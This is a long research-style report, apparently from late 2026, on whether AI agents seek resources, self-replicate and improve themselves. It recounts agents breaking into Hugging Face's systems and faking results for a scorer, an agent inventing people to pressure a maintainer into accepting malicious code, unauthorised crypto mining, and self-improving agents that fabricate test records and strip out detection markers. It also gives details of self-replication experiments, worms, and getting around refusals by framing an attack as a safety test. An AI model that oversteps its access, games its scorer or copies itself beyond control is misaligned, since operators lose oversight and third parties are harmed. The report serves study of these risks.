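| To help other agents | 21 |

The behavior in the third row comes closest to Bostrom's prediction, since these agents sought access that might be useful for many purposes. METR adds that agents often had no clear account of how the attack would help them, beyond possibly finding something interesting.

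The agents' instructions limited them to the named flaw, and many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to take part because the activity was malicious and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it would have been manipulative. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did.

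These findings have some weaknesses. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although Sol was one of the two models in the incident and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR thought the report disclosed any omission important to its conclusions. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's own report omits the prompt its researchers gave the agents.

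METR's remit did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, but OpenAI examined this. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a hidden program without seeing it. The agent got into the place where the original was stored and copied it. In another, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time. When the site offered no way to set the time, the agent took control of the machine and changed the time. Both agents received a reward, which made such behaviour more likely. Attempts to probe off-limits infrastructure became more frequent during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model.

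### Agents at the AI Security Institute

Anthropic's agents also went too far that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to attack a simulated network and could use the real internet to download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

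In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no harm from any of the cases, though in several only human vigilance had prevented it.

Some of the prompts contained an error that led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules, much like the impossible tasks in ExploitGym, but AISI also saw the behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed. OpenAI notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they could and could not do on the open internet. AISI isn't sure whether the agents always understood that the people they were deceiving were real.

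### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, after the incident. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that it was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cyber ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes it as less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

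On 28 September, AISI reported a worrying exception in new tests, where Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks put malicious code into software that other people will install, like the attempt in AISI's July test. The new tests were simulations, so no real project was at risk.

In a version of ExploitGym with a trap for agents that break the rules, the failure rate fell from 55.4 per cent for Sol to zero for Astra. The rate of obeying harmful instructions from a message board fell from 52 per cent to zero. In realistic work settings, though, Astra was only two to three times better than Sol, and it committed milder violations almost exactly as often. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that this pattern suggests OpenAI corrected Astra's behaviour in specific situations without changing the underlying tendency.

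That is plausible, because Kutasov and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a Claude model trained on cases close to their tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". But Astra's greater skill might account for some of AISI's result, since it might be able to finish an attack that Sol would have abandoned halfway.

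### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

The clearest report of an agent taking compute is *Let It Flow* (2025), by researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. It describes ROME, a model they trained to work as an agent on software and other multi-step tasks. During training, ROME opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and diverted some of the chips provided for its training to mining cryptocurrency (earning digital money by doing computations for a payment network).

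An AI agent used its training GPUs to mine cryptocurrency without being prompted to and though no task required it, according to researchers quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining*. The researchers first thought the activity was an ordinary security breach, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026).

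ROME's mining fits Omohundro's argument less well than the Hugging Face incident does. It resembles the behaviour he predicted, but digital money would not have helped ROME finish its training tasks. Intruders often use hijacked servers for mining, and people have written a lot about it, so the agent may have reproduced a familiar sequence of commands while exploring its surroundings. If so, the mining would still cost the operator money but would reveal little about what the agent was trying to achieve.

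### Bad engineering, zeal or a drive

Some commentators regard the Hugging Face incident as an engineering failure because OpenAI gave persistent agents impossible tasks and a shared service with exploitable flaws, then failed to act on its own alerts. Those mistakes explain how the agents got so far, but not why they tried. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

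Two facts suggest that the agents wanted access for a particular purpose, not out of a general drive for resources. First, 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the 22 per cent of tasks that no model had ever solved, so a task from that group was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. If the agents had a general drive for resources, those with solvable tasks should have joined in too. Second, the coordinating agent seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once others found no link between Hugging Face's systems and the programs they had to attack, although its transcript ends soon afterwards.

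The agents also showed little sign of a drive to survive. Several took part in experiments that they expected to end their runs, and one accepted what another agent called "permadeath". Bostrom's argument allows for this when other copies of the agent will carry on the work.

Excessive zeal explains more of the agents' behavior. OpenAI found that their tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when they had the standing instructions and software used in its products. But the agents had been clearly told to use the named flaw, and they spent days trying to fake having done so. They were trying to pass the test rather than do the task they had been given.

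### Whether the agents were seeking reward

Training may have taught present systems to seek passing grades. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of o3 from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader would reward.

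The Hugging Face agents similarly worked hard to deceive an automated scorer but rarely wrote about deceiving people. In OpenAI's training examples, agents had also earned rewards by taking access they did not have permission to use.

The experiments in which agents risked their own results are evidence against simple reward-seeking, but they are not conclusive. Many of the agents that volunteered believed they had already spoiled their chance of passing, and OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate. An agent might have learned to value passes in general, or to help whoever else was working on the same problem.

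Learned reward-seeking, made worse by impossible tasks and weak containment, therefore seems the best explanation of this incident. The incident also supports a modest version of Bostrom's argument, because the agents sought information and access to help them reach a goal, even though the goal was only a good mark. It gives no comparable support to his strongest prediction, that an agent will keep gathering resources without limit.

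### The dispute over human terms

The use of words such as "motive", "sacrifice" and "peer" is itself disputed. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a popular account of the incident in plain language, describing the agents in human terms. Critics including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected, and some called the account dangerously misleading. Patel defended his choice. People who agree with him think that technical vocabulary leaves the public confused about what happened, and that one can use human terms to predict the agents' behaviour without implying that they are conscious.

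The agents themselves used much of this vocabulary, calling one another peers, their group a collective and some of their actions altruistic. This is weak evidence about their inner workings, because language models learn from human writing and would probably use such words anyway. METR also relied on an AI model to summarise the transcripts, and thinks the model may have exaggerated how well coordinated the agents were.

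A reasonable test of a term is whether it predicts what the agents do. "Helping peers" does fairly well, because agents shared discoveries that brought them no benefit. "Wanting to live" does badly, because some of them volunteered to be stopped, which someone who treated the agents as people in every respect would not have predicted.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

METR wants companies to investigate the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's Frontier Risk Report documented dozens of other incidents that companies could investigate. But past transcripts alone can't show which of these explanations is right, because an agent with an impossible task would look for another way in under any of them.

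Researchers could learn more by running the same agents in a secure copy of the test and changing one condition at a time. They would count all attempts to gain unauthorized access, including failed ones.

| Change to the test | General drive for resources | Excessive zeal for the task | Reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can solve the task within the rules | Attempts continue | Attempts become rare | Attempts continue if cheating is easier |
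| The agent learns that nobody will score its work | Attempts continue | Attempts continue if the task is impossible | Attempts stop |
| An honest report that the task is impossible earns full marks | Attempts continue | Attempts may continue | The agent reports and stops |

Better containment would reduce the number of successful attempts in every cell of the table, but not necessarily the total number of attempts. The third change would be the most useful to try first, because it is easy and would also show operators whether rewarding honest failure could prevent such incidents. But the agent would have to believe the offer. The agents at OpenAI spent days preparing for a check that did not exist, so researchers would need to confirm what each agent believed about its scorer, or train the belief into the model as Højmark and colleagues did.

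## Whether AI can fund, copy and host itself

To run without its operator, an agent would have to earn money, buy compute, copy itself onto new machines and keep the copies working. Researchers have tested each of these steps, but never all four with one system.

### Earning money

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measured how much paid freelance work AI agents can finish. It uses 240 projects in 23 kinds of work, including architecture, animation and data analysis, collected mostly from professionals on freelance platforms. The agent gets the client's brief and files. Three evaluators compare its work with the professional's, and the agent passes if at least two of them think a reasonable client would accept its work.

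In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5 per cent of the projects. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2.

An agent can finish paid work and still lose money, because it also pays for its failed attempts. The median project in the index cost $200, and a few large ones raise the mean to $633. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. The table gives the expected income per attempt at the median and mean prices, assuming the agent succeeds equally often on cheap and expensive projects.

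| Model | Success rate | Income per attempt at $633 | Income per attempt at $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $32 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $261 | $83 |

At $150 an attempt, Fable 5 would lose money at both the mean and the median project price. Fable 5.2 would make $111 an attempt at the mean price and lose $67 at the median. The real results could be better, because many attempts cost less than the $150 limit, or worse, because agents may succeed mostly on low-priced projects. Manus's six successes in 2025 made up 2.5 per cent of the projects but only 1.2 per cent of their total value ($1,720 of $143,991). Six successes is a small sample, but if Fable 5.2's successes were skewed towards low-priced projects to the same degree, it would lose about $25 an attempt even at the mean price and fail the break-even condition for funding itself.

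An agent could improve its odds by accepting only jobs that it will probably finish. But it can't choose them by length, since the Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. Agents are also poor judges of finished work. The Center's AI judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3 per cent, so at least 65 per cent of the judge's passes were wrong. In one project, GPT-5.5's 3D model of a redesigned bathroom was crude, so it supplied an attractive picture that it had made with an image generator. Anyone who opened the model would have seen the mismatch. An unsupervised agent might send work like this to clients, who would ask for refunds.

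A freelancer also has to find clients, agree a price and deal with complaints. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects from their index if they required talking to the client or working in a team. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in such tests are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could do a whole profession. Mona, the agent that runs the Stockholm café, has to do the kinds of work that the index omits, and it has not made a profit.

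Competition may keep profits low even for a very capable agent. Anyone can rent Fable 5.2 and offer the same work, so the price of a job it does well should fall towards the cost of the tokens. An independent agent would pay the same token prices as its rivals and have no operator to cover its losses.

### Obtaining compute

An agent would not have to earn much to rent a machine that can run a modest open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights. A single A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, is enough and rents for $1 to $2 an hour, so one $200 project would pay for four to eight days. Opening the rental account could be harder for the agent than paying for the machine.

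The AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025), by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, tests each step separately, with 86 tasks in four domains: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of its developer's systems, setting up copies on new machines, and keeping those copies running for a long time. Models were good at renting servers through cloud providers' websites. They struggled to pass the identity checks that many providers and payment services require, to set up copies, and to keep access to the machines.

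The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 task groups. Ten tries is generous for an identity check, since a provider may block an applicant after rejecting several forged documents. AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, and warned that a model that passed every component might still fail to combine them.

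Success on AISI's replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, but that overall figure does not measure how often models pass the identity check. An agent could also avoid the check by using a seller that accepts cryptocurrency and does not ask for identification, or by paying a person to open the account.

An AI system that steals compute needs neither an identity nor an income to get it. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses an open-weight model to work out how to break into each machine it finds. They released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines seeded with common security flaws. On average it copied itself to 20.4 machines, or 61.8 per cent of the network, and the copies made further copies for about five generations. The worm did all its computing on the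 machines it took over, so each new copy cost the attacker nothing.

### What a copy contains

A complete copy of an agent includes the model's weights, the software that connects the model to its tools, and the agent's instructions and memory. The weights are by far the largest part. The weights file for one model in Palisade Research's replication study is about 119 gigabytes, while an agent's instructions and notes might fit in an email.

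Copying only an agent's instructions and memory is quick and needs no special hardware, but the copy still relies on a model running elsewhere. The agents in the Automaton project copy themselves this way, so every copy stops if the model's provider closes the accounts. A copy that has its own model weights doesn't need a provider, but it does need a machine powerful enough to run the model.

Text can also spread between agents without any agent deciding to copy itself. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) examines malicious instructions that get into the files an agent loads when it starts work, then pass to other agents. These instructions can do a lot of harm, but the models stay where they are and their operators still control them.

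The worm that Guan and colleagues built copies itself in both ways. It installs the weights on machines with a suitable chip and only the agent on smaller devices, where the agent sends its requests to the nearest machine that has a model. This lets the worm spread to devices that cannot run the model, but those devices become useless to it if defenders find the few machines that can.

### Copying from break-in to working model

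Palisade tested the steps from breaking into a machine to running a working copy there as a single task. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave each agent one machine that held a set of weights and directed the agent to a second machine running a website with a security flaw. They told the agent to break into the second machine and install a full copy of the model, its software and its prompt. A run succeeded if the new copy answered questions.

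| Model | Weights copied | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 19% | 7% |
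| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep the models' weights on their own systems. They instead installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The 81 per cent is therefore less alarming than it looks, because if Opus 4.6 had started a chain of copies, Qwen would have had to make the next one, and Qwen's success rate was 19 per cent.

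Installing the copy was harder than breaking in. Opus 4.5 gained full control of the second machine in all 37 runs in which it did not refuse, but produced a working copy in only six. Opus 4.6 broke in about as often and produced 29 working copies in 36 runs, so nearly all of the improvement came after the break-in. This fits AISI's earlier finding that models were weak at setting up copies, and shows that they can improve at it quickly.

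Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make another copy. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single prompt. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, and later copies did the same in Finland and then India, each time having to find a different security flaw. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the researchers stopped it.

That was one successful demonstration. In repeated tests with the larger Qwen model, again excluding refusals, 19 per cent of attempts succeeded at the first machine, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. The machines had different flaws, so the decline does not show that the copies were worse than the original. At 6 per cent, a copy would need about 17 attempts to produce another. Successful attempts took 30 to 60 minutes, so the copy would need 8 to 17 hours if failures took as long. It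 would also need a supply of machines with the right chips and an exploitable flaw.

### Running on household devices

Looking for a much larger supply of machines, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. The owner of such a device pays for its electricity and may never check what it is running.

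To test whether this hardware could run a useful model, they bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model with 26 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), so each box ran a piece of it. The model worked, generating 0.39 tokens a second.

At that speed, a 500-token step takes about 21 minutes and a job of 100,000 tokens takes three days. The 15 boxes would produce about 34,000 tokens a day. A model on such devices could avoid paying rent, but it would earn only about $1.35 a day, even if its tokens sold for $40 per million, Anthropic's price for Fable 5.2 output.

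Splitting a model across many devices also makes it fragile. Suppose each box is switched on and connected 95 per cent of the time (an invented figure), independently of the others. All 15 would then be available together only 46 per cent of the time. The model would need more boxes to hold spare copies of its pieces.

In a separate experiment, Zhou and Freeman connected eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices and put a worm on one of them to find the other machines, copy itself to them and get a model working on each. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

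The two experiments therefore succeeded with different models. Gemma 4 ran on the real boxes, but models of its size could not complete the process, and GLM-5.2 completed it only on simulated devices. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They also found that a 9-billion-parameter model could get a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried, which suggests that unfamiliar devices would not be much of an obstacle.

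Small models can also make up for some of their weakness by leaving notes for later copies. With these notes, success at setting up a model rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. Agents in the earlier studies had found this step the hardest.

An informal test shows how unreliable the smallest models still are. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, installed a model with 1 billion parameters on a home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory and gave it a list of three devices it could control. The model reported switching on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist.

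### How easy the tests were

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, dismissed the Anthropic study as "engineered to succeed". Nolan quotes him objecting that the researchers' own software had launched the worm, that the worm had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no password. Even with these advantages, he said, the experiment had not demonstrated what the study's title suggested.

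Zhou and Freeman had already conceded much of this. According to Saxton, they call their results an upper bound because the machines had no authentication, and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also noted that the researchers had removed some security steps. Kurtzer is right that the study does not show a small model spreading through real homes. But the study's forecast depends on how fast small models improve, and leaving out the passwords affects only how much a model would have to improve before it became dangerous.

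Much the same criticism applies to Palisade's tests, and Air and colleagues acknowledge most of it. Each target had one easily exploited flaw and none of the usual defences, such as software that detects intruders. The website stored a login for the whole machine, which real websites rarely do. The prompt also told the agent which machine to attack. Air and colleagues reply that their main contribution is the copying that follows a break-in, and that agents are getting better at breaking in.

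The Hugging Face incident supports that reply, because agents got into a real company's production machines without anyone asking them to. Guan and colleagues add that their worm used published warnings to exploit three flaws that became public only after its model's training ended. So using easy targets probably overstates how often an agent would succeed today, but the result is still relevant.

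The objection that the researchers asked for the copying is stronger, at least against the idea that AI systems will escape by themselves, because all these studies measured ability. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not copy their weights, and AISI had found no evidence by late 2025 of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Some evidence suggests that particular circumstances can produce such attempts. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent for a control.

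The objection applies much less to the danger that someone will release such an agent deliberately. A criminal can write the same prompt as a researcher, and the safeguards in open-weight models are weak. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 77 of its 124 first attempts, but Air and colleagues found that describing the attack as a competition or a safety test could get around the refusals. An agent running on machines that its creator cannot reach is just as independent as one that escaped on its own.

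Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, accepts the results but argues that the threat is less novel than it seems. Computer worms have copied themselves for decades, and the WannaCry worm of 2017 encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days. Zhou and Freeman expect their kind of replicator to double only every few days. At one doubling every four days, it would take 80 days to grow from one device to about a million. Repairing the flaw that an ordinary worm uses has usually been enough to stop it, but an AI worm can then try something else.

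The speed of improvement is also new. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Casanova-Mazet, an outside expert, pointed to the rise from 6 to 81 per cent within a year, though other experts thought it too soon to panic. OpenAI and Anthropic have given replication less weight in their safety rules. OpenAI has moved it to a research category, so it no longer affects whether a model can be released, and Anthropic dropped it from one of its main capability thresholds in 2026.

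### The weakest step

Keeping copies running on suitable machines is now the weakest step. It is also doubtful that an agent can earn a profit, but it doesn't need one if it can run on stolen compute. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is finding servers that have the right chips, are reachable from the internet and have a flaw that the model can exploit. Staying on a server is even harder, because a running model uses a lot of processing power and the server's owner may notice. None of these experiments shows a copy surviving for months while people try to remove it.

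The most capable models would have the most difficulty copying and hosting themselves. An agent running on Fable 5.2 would first have to get its weights past Anthropic's security, which none of these studies tested, and then find hardware to run them on. Nolan reports that some leading models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a 5-trillion-parameter model would fill the memory of 63 A100 chips, which would cost $1,500 to $3,000 a day to rent.

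Smaller models can run on far more machines but are less able to make use of them. Zhou and Freeman expect a model that fits on household devices to reach the level of GLM-5.2, and if one does, suitable machines will no longer be scarce. Such a model could persist on hardware that nobody is watching, but unless it ran much faster than 0.39 tokens a second, it would take days to do work that a model in a data centre finishes in minutes.

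## Whether AI can improve itself without human researchers

An agent that set itself up on a rented or stolen machine would start with the abilities its weights gave it. To improve, it would have to do the work that researchers at AI companies now do. Keeping notes needs almost no hardware, and an agent can rewrite its own software for tens of thousands of dollars, but training a successor to a leading model takes a data centre.

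### Memory and stored knowledge

An agent with a memory ends a task by writing down what it tried and what happened. Before a later step, ordinary software searches these notes, often by turning each note and the current question into lists of numbers and picking the notes whose numbers are closest to the question's. The software then adds the best matches to the context window, where the model processes them like any other text.

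An agent's notes take effect at once, and an operator can read, correct or delete them. But an agent with many notes can read only a small fraction of them at a time. For example, a hypothetical agent with 5,000 notes of 200 tokens each, and 20,000 tokens of its context window available for them, can read 100 notes at any step, or 2 per cent of the total.

Changing the weights would make the search unnecessary, because the lesson would become part of the model. However, the adjustments that fit new examples also change weights that older abilities depend on, a problem that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Continual learning means learning from new experience without such forgetting. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a small model write its own study material about a passage and train on it. The model then correctly answered 47 per cent of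 questions about the passage without having it in its prompt, compared with 33.5 per cent after training on the passage alone. But its answers about earlier passages got worse as it trained on new ones.

Results from 2026 are mixed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems get better at a hard task by attempting it repeatedly. It concluded in July that they struggle to do so. However, the worm that Zhou and Freeman tested was about twice as successful at setting up a model once earlier copies had left notes. This is probably because written instructions for setting up software can be reused, while a player facing a new position needs a general lesson, which is harder to write down.

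### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Rewriting its own software can give an agent abilities that notes cannot. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003, a program that would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change would help. Such proofs are hardly ever available for practical software. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaced proof with testing. It began with a simple coding agent, a language model that could run commands and edit files, and repeated this loop:

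1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. A model reads the record of the parent's attempts at programming tasks and suggests one change to its code.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make the change.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

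Keeping weaker agents matters because a change that hurts performance at first may make a later improvement possible. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a sample from SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs, compared with 20 per cent for the original. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had improved their own editing tools and learned to write several solutions and choose among them. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000.

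The model's weights never changed, and models with new weights have since raised SWE-bench scores by more. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models went from low single digits on the benchmark to nearly full marks in two years.

Some agents also learned to cheat. One wrote a false record of tests it had never run. When the researchers gave the system the task of reducing these fabrications, an agent removed the markers the detection software relied on and got a perfect score without solving the problem. An agent that improves by raising a score needs a score it cannot tamper with, and in this case people had to notice the tampering.

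Two successors automate more of the self-improvement process. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent's own score poorly predicts how well its descendants will perform, so it chooses which agents to modify based on their descendants' results. *Hyperagents* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows agents to rewrite both the code that does the task and the procedure that proposes changes. People still choose the tasks and how to score them.

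### Claude's share of the work at Anthropic

Training a successor is hard because someone has to decide what the new model should learn and which experiments are worth their cost. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI systems already do much of this work at leading companies, and that some observers take this as a sign that fully automated AI research is on the way.

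Anthropic has published the most about its own case. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company added to its main codebase in May 2026, and over 90 per cent by September, according to Infobae (October 2026). The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

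Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The gain depends on how slow the original code was, so a real training run is unlikely to become 52 times faster.

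In another experiment, agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Their method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

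Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement about what to do next in research. It selected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 per cent of the time. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, a model with those scores would win about 42 per cent of comparisons. That would be impressive, but would not yet justify leaving the model in charge of the research.

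In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may favour a closely related model, though a constant bias would affect the level more than the rise. The share of work is also a poor measure of its importance, because one decision by a person can direct hundreds of hours of work by agents.

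Two data points support very different forecasts. A straight line through 1 per cent in February and 26 per cent in August reaches 50 per cent in February 2027 and 100 per cent a year later. An S-shaped curve through the same points passes 50 per cent in October 2026 and 90 per cent by February 2027. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the research by mid-2027 and perhaps does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

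### An outside estimate of the speed-up

A company can hand over a lot of work to AI without making faster progress, so METR tried to measure progress directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on unreleased models, staffing and compute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the speedup were near 1.3 times or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

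METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. If AI accounts for that share of the added speed, progress is running at twice the old rate instead of 1.2 times, which makes it about two thirds faster than it would be without AI. This is compatible with Anthropic's August risk report, which, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), described research as significantly faster because of AI but not yet twice as fast.

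The estimate is fragile. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included, as Lorica noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than others. Outsiders cannot easily settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also expects measurement to get harder, which is one of the main conclusions of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

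The public data so far can be explained without AI speeding up AI research. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, but attributed it to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. On Epoch's main index, the leading models have improved at a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. A single invention that made progress faster would produce this pattern. Mowshowitz answers that the acceleration at Anthropic is much clearer once unreleased models are counted. He may be right, but the public would have to rely on data that only a few people have seen.

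### Google DeepMind's steadier record

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. Decrypt (October 2026) reported that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that the company credited Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

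At Google, the share of code changes in which AI did at least about three quarters of the work rose from 44 per cent in April to 91 per cent in September, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). But about 88 per cent of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. He used the term for systems that help scientists design, train and debug new models, which is much less demanding than a model building its successor alone. His claim and the October report's can both be true, because if each advance is harder than the one before, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to keep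 its old pace. Google also released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks that autumn, but frequent releases are poor evidence of faster progress, since a company can release smaller improvements more often. The October report deserves more weight because it was designed to measure the speed-up.

### Compute, steering and research taste

AI agents can write code for experiments much faster than a laboratory can run the experiments. Suppose a laboratory has enough compute for 100 experiments a month, and its researchers used to prepare 50. If agents prepared 200, the laboratory could still run only 100, twice as many as before. Further gains would have to come from experiments that use less compute or from choosing more useful ones.

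The benefit of choosing which ideas to test depends on how accurate the judge is. Suppose one idea in ten is good, the 200 ideas come in random pairs, and the laboratory tests the more promising idea from each pair. Choosing by coin toss yields 10 good ideas a month. When only one idea in a pair is good, a judge who picks it 77 per cent of the time finds about 15 good ideas a month, and one who picks it 60 per cent of the time finds about 12.

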